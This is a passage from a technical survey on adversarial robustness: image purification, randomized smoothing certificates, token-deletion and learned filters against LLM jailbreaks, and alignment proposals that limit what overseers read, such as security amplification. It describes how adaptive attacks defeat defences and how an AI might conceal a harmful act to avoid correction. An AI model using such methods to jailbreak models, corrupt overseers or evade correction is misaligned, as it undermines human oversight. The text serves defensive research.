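
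The language model that rewrites the inputs is sometimes better at the task than the classifier it rewrites them for. It scored 71.8% on toxicity, higher than any of the three classifiers with LLM-TTA, but did worse than BERT on sentiment and news. Rewriting is also unsuitable for tasks that depend on exact wording, such as finding a quotation that answers a question.

Later results with larger models are mixed. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite texts in the style of given examples before classifying them. Rewriting product reviews this way raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.0% for Mixtral, the largest model tested, but lowered it from 71.3% to 67.3% for Llama 2 7B, the smallest. On 100 medical cases, accuracy rose from 37% to 41% for Mixtral and fell from 21% to 16% for Llama 2 13B.

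Yang and colleagues also noticed that the models often made sentences more neutral or positive in tone, unless the sentences were explicitly negative. This may explain why, in O'Brien and colleagues' results, rewriting caused slightly more new mistakes than corrections on negative reviews and helped only with harmless texts in the toxicity task. If a moderation system softens an insult before checking for insults, it removes the evidence it needs. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that rewriting by language models similarly weakened stylistic signs of authors' traits, such as age and empathy, and pushed classifiers towards one dominant answer, such as "older" for authors of every age group.

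### Invented and erased content

A translator trained to produce typical images can add features missing from the original or remove real ones. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated both faults with brain tumours, using networks trained to convert one type of MRI scan, Flair, into another, T1. One of the methods, CycleGAN, learns from unmatched collections of the two types. It rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real T1 scans and that a third network can convert back into the original.

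Half the Flair scans in training showed tumours. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100% and then translated 300 new scans. In place of a doctor, they used a classifier with 80% accuracy to look for tumours in the results. The more T1 training scans had tumours, the more tumours the classifier found in CycleGAN's translations. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when all the T1 training scans were healthy, and added tumours to healthy patients' scans when all of them had tumours.

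To match a collection with fewer tumours, the network has to remove some, which is an example of the label-frequency problem from the previous section. Requiring the network to convert each scan back doesn't prevent this, because it can use other parts of the image to hide the information it needs for the reconstruction.

Another network learned from matched pairs of scans to predict each T1 pixel. It changed the diagnosis least, but it too failed on tumours when trained only on scans of healthy patients. It would presumably fail in the same way on any disease missing from its training data. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to diagnose from translated scans, but they do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

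Current models still have these faults. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2 can add objects or people that aren't there to complex scenes, and that its results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Jadon and colleagues show an example in which a less carefully designed prompt led an image editor to remove a car along with the snow. The effect can be small, though. When *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) used a video diffusion model to make edited driving scenes look more realistic, a measure of how well lane markings kept their true positions fell only from 52.1 to 51.0.

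In medicine, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) warns that generative models may add false structures to scans or remove relevant ones, and calls for standard ways to measure this. Kim and colleagues found that three common measures of image quality scored restorations with invented content higher than slightly blurred but correct images. Human judgement is unreliable too, as two experts who marked the invented regions in 50 images had an agreement score of only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

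Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, studied networks that predict how a tissue sample would look after chemical staining. They stopped training some networks early to produce faulty images. Three pathologists rated the images without seeing the chemically stained tissue, and accepted some that were realistic but false. An automatic checker, AQuA, translated each image several times between its stained and unstained forms and used the resulting sequence to judge it. Of 127 kidney images, it rejected all 61 from the faulty networks and accepted all 66 from the good ones. The comparison favours AQuA somewhat, because the pathologists were rating the quality of the staining, and AQuA had trained on images from similar half-trained networks. However, it also detected the failures of an overfitted network,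 a type absent from its training.

One way to limit invented detail is to use the large generative model only in training. In *Generative Manifold Distillation*, Hu, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter model to improve degraded photographs from a new domain, discarded results with low quality scores, and trained a smaller restoration network on the rest. They also kept training the smaller network on the original pairs of degraded and clean photographs, to keep it from drifting from the actual content. The smaller network runs without the large model's delay. But the filter may let through realistic invented detail with a high quality score.

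A harder problem is that translation can erase what makes an input important. If an editor makes the coffee robot's counter look like the training images, it may remove the vase or turn it into a mug. Prompting the editor to keep every object preserves the vase, but then the controller still receives an unfamiliar image.

Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, try to correct for changed surroundings while keeping new objects recognisable as new. With a deer on a foggy road, for example, they want to remove the effect of the fog but still recognise the deer as new. Their method works on a model's internal features instead of pixels. It sorts each batch of images into those that probably show known classes and those that probably don't. From the first group it learns a correction that returns the average and spread of the features to their training values, while preserving how similar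 the images are to one another. It then applies the same correction to the second group. This assumes that the whole batch has the same kind of shift, such as fog. In the robot's kitchen, the method could learn a lighting correction from images of mugs in dim light and apply it to an image of the vase, which would still register as unfamiliar.

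## Defending against an attacker, from filters to proofs

Unlike fog, darkness or new furniture, which change an image without regard to the model, an attacker searches for the change that harms the model most. An attacker with access to an image classifier can usually make it answer wrongly by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Purification tries to remove such changes before the image reaches the classifier, much as translation tries to remove fog. But an attacker who knows about the purifier can look for changes that survive it, so success against older attacks is little evidence that a purifier will stop new ones.

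Researchers usually give the attacker a budget, such as 8/255, which lets it change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a system still classifies correctly under attack.

### Early filters

Two early filters were reduced colour depth, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Suppose a filter rounds to eight levels, about 36 apart. If every value rises by 4, only about one in nine crosses a rounding boundary, so the filter erases most of the change. But about 22% of values lie within 4 of a boundary. An attacker who knows the filter can push only those values across the boundary, and the filter then enlarges each small change to about 36.

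These filters seemed to work because most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's search stalls even though harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Attacks adapted to these defences, for example by using a smooth approximation of a step with no useful gradient, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six defences used methods such as JPEG compression and reduced colour depth to transform photographs before classification, and the attack reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

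A defence that trained the classifier on attacked images, and didn't depend on hiding the gradient, held up better. It had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence has only hidden the gradient. One sign is that random search finds harmful changes that the gradient search misses. Another is that a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. An attacker with no budget limit should always succeed, so an unlimited attack that fails is a poor test of the defence.

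### Diffusion purification

Like DDA, DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its original 2022 evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Two later evaluations found about 46%, and another, which controlled the purifier's randomness, found 16.8%.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, explain most of this drop. A diffusion purifier draws new random noise each time it runs, so an attacker designs a change to the input for one draw, but the purifier then uses another. Yuezhang and Wei removed this mismatch by using the same noise for the attack and the test.

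| Images and budget | New noise each time | New noise, attack averaged over several draws | Same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

When Yuezhang and Wei fixed the noise, accuracy on unattacked images hardly changed. They count the robustness that remained as genuine and attribute the rest to the difficulty of attacking a random system. By that measure, about a third of the robustness was genuine in the CIFAR-10 test and a little under half in the ImageNet test.

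Researchers disagree about how to treat the rest. Noise hinders an attacker, who can't predict the next draw. But an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly gets a new draw each time. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time. Better attacks may also reduce the benefit. The averaged attack in the table had a correlation of only 0.17 with the attack designed for the noise in the test, and Yuezhang and Wei predict that a closer match would lower robust accuracy further.

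They attribute the genuine part to compression of the space around each image. Let f be the purifier with its noise fixed, x an image and η a small change. The compression rate is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

the fraction of the change's size that remains after purification. With 10 noise steps, the rate was 0.55 and robust accuracy was 0.1%. With 100 steps, the rate was 0.23 and robust accuracy 23.7%, and with 150 steps they were 0.20 and 35.3%. A smaller remaining change is less likely to carry the image across a boundary between classes. From the compression rate and the size of change that the classifier could withstand on each image, Yuezhang and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0% for the 100-step purifier, close to the measured 23.7%.

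Purification doesn't recover the original image. It moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, from an average distance of 1.08 units to 3.64. As a group, the purified images did look more like natural photographs, but this resemblance didn't consistently predict robustness across purifiers and settings, so it isn't enough to explain the protection. The compression acts mostly on changes that make an image unlike a natural photograph, and largely preserves those that turn one natural-looking photograph into another, which the classifier needs to tell a cat from a dog.

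### Realistic compression

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) revisited compression filters, using attacks designed for each one. Besides JPEG, they tested neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Two of these, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting. When it is high, the network fills in lost detail with plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack they tried on each filter.

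| Filter | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

Räber and colleagues argue that realism keeps the reconstruction within the classifier's training distribution and that the invented texture hides what remains of the attack. They found no sign that the filters merely hid the gradient, but most of their attacks ran for only ten steps and they tried only one kind of attack on MRIC, so longer or better attacks may lower these figures. Their explanation is also uncertain, because Yuezhang and Wei found no consistent link between realism and robustness in diffusion purifiers. The realistic settings may also compress the attacker's changes more strongly.

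Keeping the choice of filter secret offers little protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, prepared attacks against one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight other defences, including blurring, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers. The attacks used no information from the defences under test, yet succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with a budget of 4/255. Switching at random between such purifiers would help little, because one attack can work on many of them. The test didn't include the realistic compressors.

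### Randomized smoothing

Any robust accuracy measured in this way can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction, whatever the method of attack. Randomized smoothing provides one by making the noise part of a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
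2. Run an ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
4. Calculate from the vote how far an attacker could move the input without changing the winner.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large that distance is. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction can't change if the attacker moves the input by less than

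R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which each range from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cow", and the other 10% all go to "camel". The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Within this radius, an attacker could change a single colour value by 163 out of 255, 100 values by 16 each, or all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by less than half a level each. The noise in each copy is about 300 times as large as the radius, so it masks the attacker's change.

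More noise may not increase the radius much, because it also makes the classifier less certain. If σ doubles to 1 and the share for "cow" falls to 75%, the radius is only 0.67.

### Why the proof works

A rough version of the proof uses total variation distance. The original and attacked images differ, but the distributions of their noisy copies overlap. If the images are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between these distributions is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. The share of votes for "cow" can't differ between the two images by more than this. A 90% share therefore stays above half as long as the total variation distance is below 0.4, which for σ = 0.5 means a change smaller than 0.52.

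Cohen and colleagues raise this to 0.64 by working out which classifier would be most vulnerable. Take the case of two classes:

1. Fix the attacker's change. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original's noisy copies "cow", find the one that gives the fewest "cow" votes after the change.
2. That classifier should use "cow" for points that are common around the original image but rare around the attacked one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, how common a point is in one relative to the other depends only on its position along the direction of the change.
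3. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. To label 90% of the original cloud "cow", it must place the boundary 1.28σ from the original image.
4. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary leaves a "cow" share of Φ(1.28 − d/σ). This stays above half as long as d is less than 1.28σ, which is 0.64 for σ = 0.5.

For example, after a change of 0.3, "cow" still gets at least 75% of the votes. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the flat-boundary classifier produces the same shares and changes its answer just beyond 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on how the ordinary classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

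Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label "cow", a cautious estimate at 99.9% confidence is about 89%, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius above about 3.2σ. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in this case.

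### Accuracy and the choice of noise

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images too. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of ImageNet test images that the system classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
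| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Larger images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels weakens it. A 224 × 224 photograph can contain four times as much noise as a 56 × 56 version and look just as clear when shrunk to that size.

No single noise level works well for both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose the noise level for each input. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the second network also votes over noisy copies of the input and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. To train the second network, Sun and colleagues certified each training image at several noise levels and used the level with the largest radius as the target. On ImageNet, the method improved certified accuracy over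 earlier methods by 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at radius 1.0 and 9.1% at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains at radii of 0.5 to 1.0 were between 15.6% and 20.0%, and the method took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

Another approach avoids random votes by building a network whose output can't change faster than its input. The margin between the top two classes then gives a certificate with no sampling error. Such networks used to be small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. These networks need a special architecture, whereas smoothing works with almost any classifier.

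### Denoising before the vote

Engineers can use denoised smoothing to certify a classifier that they can't retrain on noisy images. They put a denoiser in front of the classifier, which turns each noisy copy into a clean-looking image before classification. The certificate remains valid because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one classifier. Since 2022, researchers have used diffusion models as the denoiser, set to the noise level that matches σ. They remove all the noise in one step because errors accumulate over many steps and each certificate requires denoising thousands of copies.

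Like DiffPure, this method adds noise to the image and then removes it. DiffPure classifies one random version of the image, which is hard for an attacker to predict, but that doesn't guarantee the attack will fail. Smoothing takes a vote over many random versions, and its proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system generates them.

The denoised images can still be unfamiliar. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show why with a short calculation. The noisy copy is x + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The denoiser estimates the noise as ε̂ and subtracts it, which leaves

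x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, higher noise levels left the denoised copies further from the originals, both in pixel values and in a measure of how different they look. Denoising is meant to remove covariate shift, but these errors introduce another shift for the classifier, which was trained on clean photographs.

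The remedy is to train the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also adjust the noise in each training image to make the denoised result especially hard to classify. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Further trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
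| Further trained on hard denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, so each percentage point is one image. On 500 images from CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from 30.6% to 48.8% with ordinary denoised images and to 54.6% with hard ones. But at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a method without a denoiser did better, scoring 74.9% compared with 69.6% for the paper's method.

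### Deleting tokens at random

Attackers also target language models with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Gaussian noise makes little sense for text, but deleting tokens at random can serve the same purpose. The system makes many copies of a prompt, deletes a different random set of tokens from each, and takes a vote across the copies on whether to refuse.

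If an attacker controls r of a prompt's N tokens and each copy keeps k, the probability that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 hostile tokens among 100, a copy that keeps 20 avoids them all about 9.5% of the time. Keeping only 5 raises this to about 58%, but 5 tokens rarely carry the question.

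The certificate follows from comparing the original prompt with an altered one. If the system keeps the same positions in both, the two copies are identical with probability ρ. The share of votes for any answer can therefore differ by at most 1 − ρ. In the worst case the winner loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the result is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The left side can't exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half. If 10 of the 100 tokens are hostile and 5 tokens are kept, the winning answer needs more than about 92% of the votes. If 20 are kept, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

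Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B to work with prompts that have some tokens deleted. The system deletes tokens only from the user's text and always keeps the developer's instructions and the formatting, which they assume an attacker can't change. It stops the model from attending to the deleted tokens rather than replacing them with blanks, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. In training, the model judged whether each request was harmful from a version with tokens deleted at random, and the share of tokens kept varied each time.

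With 70% of tokens kept, the success rate of one widely used automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Cheng and colleagues also report certificates covering a median of 8 changed tokens at this setting, but these don't follow from their proof. Their theorem requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold derived in the proof is 2(1 − ρ), as above.

An example shows that the theorem's condition is too weak. Suppose every thinned copy of a harmful prompt gets a refusal, and the attacker changes one of the prompt's 100 tokens to a trigger that makes the model comply whenever it appears. If each copy keeps 70 tokens, 70% of copies contain the trigger, so the vote changes to compliance. Yet the condition is met, because with ρ at 0.3 the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4, and the original lead was 1.

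The next table shows the largest number of changed tokens that the correct condition can cover, even with a unanimous vote. It also shows the accuracy Cheng and colleagues report on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Most changed tokens covered in a 100-token prompt | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 48.6% |
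| 30% | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 68.3% |

Training on thinned prompts seems to help the model, since it loses little accuracy when half the tokens are missing. But keeping half or more of the tokens gives no certified robustness, and when few enough are kept to certify robustness to several changes, the model loses much of its ability to answer. The low attack success rate at 70% was measured only against particular attacks, as were the results for purifiers, so a new attack could raise it.

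### Learning which tokens to keep

Random deletion removes useful and hostile tokens at the same rate. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IBProtector, which learns which tokens to keep. A small language model gives each token a probability of being kept, and the system replaces the tokens it drops with full stops. The training objective, adapted from the information bottleneck, rewards masked prompts that still lead the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. It also pushes each token's probability of being kept towards a target, usually one half, and penalises choices that break the text into fragments.

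The filter is meant to break up the text around the request while leaving the request readable, so that the main model's safety training can take effect. It doesn't have to recognise the attack. The table gives success rates on two models from 2023 for attacks that rewrite the request in persuasive language and attacks that add a string of odd tokens.

| Model | Rewritten request, no filter | Rewritten request, IBProtector | Added tokens, no filter | Added tokens, IBProtector |
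|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 87.5% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 67.5% | 16.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |

The filter also worked on three kinds of attack absent from its training, cutting their overall success rate on Vicuna from 88.6% to 18.9%. It had little effect on how often the models answered ordinary trivia questions. Vicuna answered 96.5% of them with the filter and 97.8% without it, though this measure doesn't check whether the answers were correct. Lowering the target share of tokens blocked more attacks but made the model reply more often that the prompt was unclear.

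Protection was much weaker when the attacker could revise each prompt after seeing the filtered system's answers. Within 20 rounds, such attacks succeeded in 52% of 50 cases on Vicuna and 36% on LLaMA-2, compared with 92% and 52% without the filter. An attacker can influence a learned filter's choices by changing the prompt, whereas random deletion selects positions independently of the text, which makes its proof possible.

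Liu and colleagues also caution that the masked prompts aren't fluent and may be unfamiliar to models other than the one used in training. The filter reduced attacks on several other models in their tests, but it relies on the main model to recognise and refuse what remains.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to changes of a stated kind and size to one given input. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of prediction and doesn't show that the prediction is right. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input with probability 0.75. Smoothing would certify all its answers, including the wrong ones.

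An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong answer. If the deployer knows that any attack stays within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the attack did not change the prediction, but in practice nobody can enforce that limit on an attacker. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use certificates to rule out places to search, and advise developers to show them only to trusted users.

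The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Shifting a striped picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of colour values and put it far outside the radius, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Rotating a picture can do the same. The token certificate above covers substitutions in a prompt of fixed length, but a jailbreak may add a paragraph or rephrase the whole request.

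Inputs that are novel in other ways are usually much further away. Suppose a vase covers 2,000 pixels in the coffee robot's camera image, and each of their three colour values differs from the bare counter's by 100 out of 255. The images with and without the vase are then about 30 units apart, ten times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' table, so a certificate for the bare counter doesn't cover the counter with the vase. A larger radius wouldn't help, because a certificate that covered both images would prove that the model gives the same answer whether or not the vase is there.

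## Limiting what an AI or its overseer is shown, as an alignment measure

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed limiting inputs for two purposes. One is to protect an overseer, the person or system that judges and trains an AI, from inputs that would corrupt its judgement. The other is to keep an AI from learning facts that would help it deceive its overseer or tell a test from real use.

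An overseer might stop cooperating after reading a misleading argument, a threat or a trick. The certificates in the previous section don't protect against this, because they cover small changes to a given input, not new arguments. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method he called security amplification, in which each overseer sees so little at a time that researchers could search for harmful inputs in advance.

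### Security amplification

The proposal is part of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a plan in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to reproduce the team's answers, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round.

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), distinguishes two kinds of overseer for this plan. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as it can. If one copy reads something corrupting, it can pass it on to the others, and the risk grows with the size of the team. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Security amplification uses low-bandwidth overseers:

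1. Researchers choose a level of complexity below which they believe every query is harmless, and they test that belief by searching for exceptions.
2. A group of overseers divides each harder question into simpler subquestions. No member reads the whole question. They pass its parts around as sealed messages, such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", and open a part only when they have to.
3. They keep dividing until every piece is below the chosen level, then combine the answers in the same way.
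4. Developers train a model to give the group's answers and build the next group from copies of it.

Suppose an overseer breaks down whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. In the divided system, a different copy of the overseer reads each word, so sending the phrase no longer works. The attacker has to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and they can vary their wording at random to make that unlikely. If each round makes the simplest successful attack more complex, attacks should eventually become too hard to find.

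A misleading argument is harder to guard against, because someone has to judge it. Christiano hoped that overseers could decide whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without opening all three. He acknowledged that an argument might stay convincing however abstractly the group examined it, in which case further splitting wouldn't stop it. But he doubted that anyone could then be sure the argument was wrong.

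The plan requires each subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from. To define this, Christiano imagined a person making up queries at random. If µ(Q) is the probability of the query Q, its complexity is −log₂ µ(Q) bits. Half the time, the person invents a question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would arise in answering it. The probability of a subquestion Q′ is therefore at least

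µ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) Σᵢ µ(Qᵢ),

where the Qᵢ are all the questions that lead to Q′. The subquestion is simpler than its own parent question if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must discard about 5 bits about the original. Put another way, someone who reads only the subquestion must have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original. "When did this event happen?" could pass, because it arises in asking whether the event caused the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, and many other things. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one.

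### How small the pieces are

Christiano estimated that one person inventing a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for harmful queries would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten people's work would be equivalent to testing 20 million to 2 billion random queries. He therefore felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know at what size between these a set would start to contain attacks. Nobody has run the search, so 10⁸ and 10³⁰ are both guesses.

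Choosing one item from 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and one from 10³⁰ about 100 bits. Saunders converts the two sizes into familiar units.

| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ | Set of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

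Typical text allows more words because each word makes the next one easier to predict. Even at the unsafe end of the range, an overseer could view only one long sentence or an image patch smaller than five by five pixels. No single overseer judging the coffee robot's video would see a vase, so the group would have to infer one from reports about edges and shading.

### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

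Christiano accepted that dividing tasks this finely destroys some abilities. He gave the example of translation, which Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, had suggested. Translators rely on mostly intuitive knowledge of French, which they apply when they read a whole sentence, so the translation gets worse if no overseer may read the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the overseers may know no French and be able to suggest little more than a dictionary.

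In a later discussion, Christiano described how a group might still work out a sentence's meaning. It would try every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask for the likely meanings of each half, and ask which combinations of those meanings were plausible. It would do the same for each half. The test sentence, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, had a second, less obvious reading. Christiano wasn't sure the group could find it without searching a very large database of sentences or deliberately trying out similar meanings.

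He argued that such losses are tolerable if the limited overseers remain universal, meaning enough of them working together could still become arbitrarily capable. They could relearn what they had lost from books, data and human experts, provided they could judge when those sources were safe to rely on. Whether a set of such small queries can be universal is an open question.

Christiano's procedure could also produce a system that falls behind one trained directly on translations. Neural networks can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but his procedure requires explicit linguistic analysis, which may be harder to learn. Christiano agreed that amplification in general can only reach abilities through intermediate skills that the model can learn.

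### The lookup-table objection

If the set of possible inputs is finite, researchers could record what the overseer does with each one and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Only high-bandwidth overseers resemble the large team of sensible humans that people may be picturing when they expect the plan to work. With low bandwidth, humans have to work out explicitly how to reason, even about philosophical questions, before the AI can learn it from them. Saunders ended up more worried about whether the plan would work.

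Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) applies the translation example to an overseer's corrigibility, which here means trying to help users while keeping them in control. Dai argues that people know how to do this intuitively, as a translator knows French, by drawing on unspoken knowledge of what others mean and want. They can apply that knowledge only to a whole request, so an overseer that receives fragments would take language too literally. Asked to make money for its user, it might hack into a bank without knowing that the user would object. An overseer that learns from outside experts faces the same choice between large and small inputs, because large pieces of text can corrupt the experts and small ones don't capture what they know.

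Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a mistake, not a failure of corrigibility, but that concealing the hack to avoid correction would be such a failure. He wanted small queries to guarantee that the AI never works against correction, and hoped that its understanding of people would improve as the group grew. That narrows what the small queries have to achieve, but leaves early systems prone to literal-minded mistakes. Dai doubted that such systems would be both useful and safe. Christiano thought they wouldn't necessarily be much more dangerous than a human assistant.

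Dai also asked why anyone would use people as "human transistors" when a program could carry out the same small steps. Christiano answered that people handling small inputs can still express much more than hand-written rules. More importantly, he said, the explicit procedure might be far too slow to run, and IDA could train a fast model to approximate it. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a successful version of the plan would use an explicit procedure that people understand.

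Christiano described a game as evidence that small pieces of an input can be enough. Two debaters argue about the contents of a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with claims about lines and angles. If they eventually disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, he believed an honest debater could win quite easily. A commenter objected that this works only for differences people can put into words. People can reliably tell apart two similar faces in photographs without being able to explain how.

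Christiano later added a note to his proposal, saying that he still found the general approach plausible but that it had become clear that dividing questions this way couldn't work on its own.

### Experiments on splitting questions

*What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments by Ought, a research organisation, on whether people could solve complex problems together if each had little context. More than 60 people worked over 150 hours a week in total. Ought first split up the tasks themselves, then switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. Each judge could read 650 characters (roughly 110 words), about three times the larger of Saunders's limits. Language models that tried to divide questions automatically reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex factual questions.

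In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked participants to check arguments for claims about film reviews one step at a time. Evaluation without supporting arguments did no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones, but evaluation with one or two levels of argument beat chance across a range of settings. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but noted methodological limitations.

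OpenAI ran its first amplification experiments without human overseers, using five toy problems with known solutions, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. A model learned to solve whole problems from a training signal that supplied only small steps, such as joining two paths into a longer one. This shows that the training loop can work when someone already knows a correct way to divide the problem.

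EleutherAI, a research group, measured how errors accumulate across steps by comparing GPT-3's accuracy on nested arithmetic when the model answered at once and when it solved one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Answered at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

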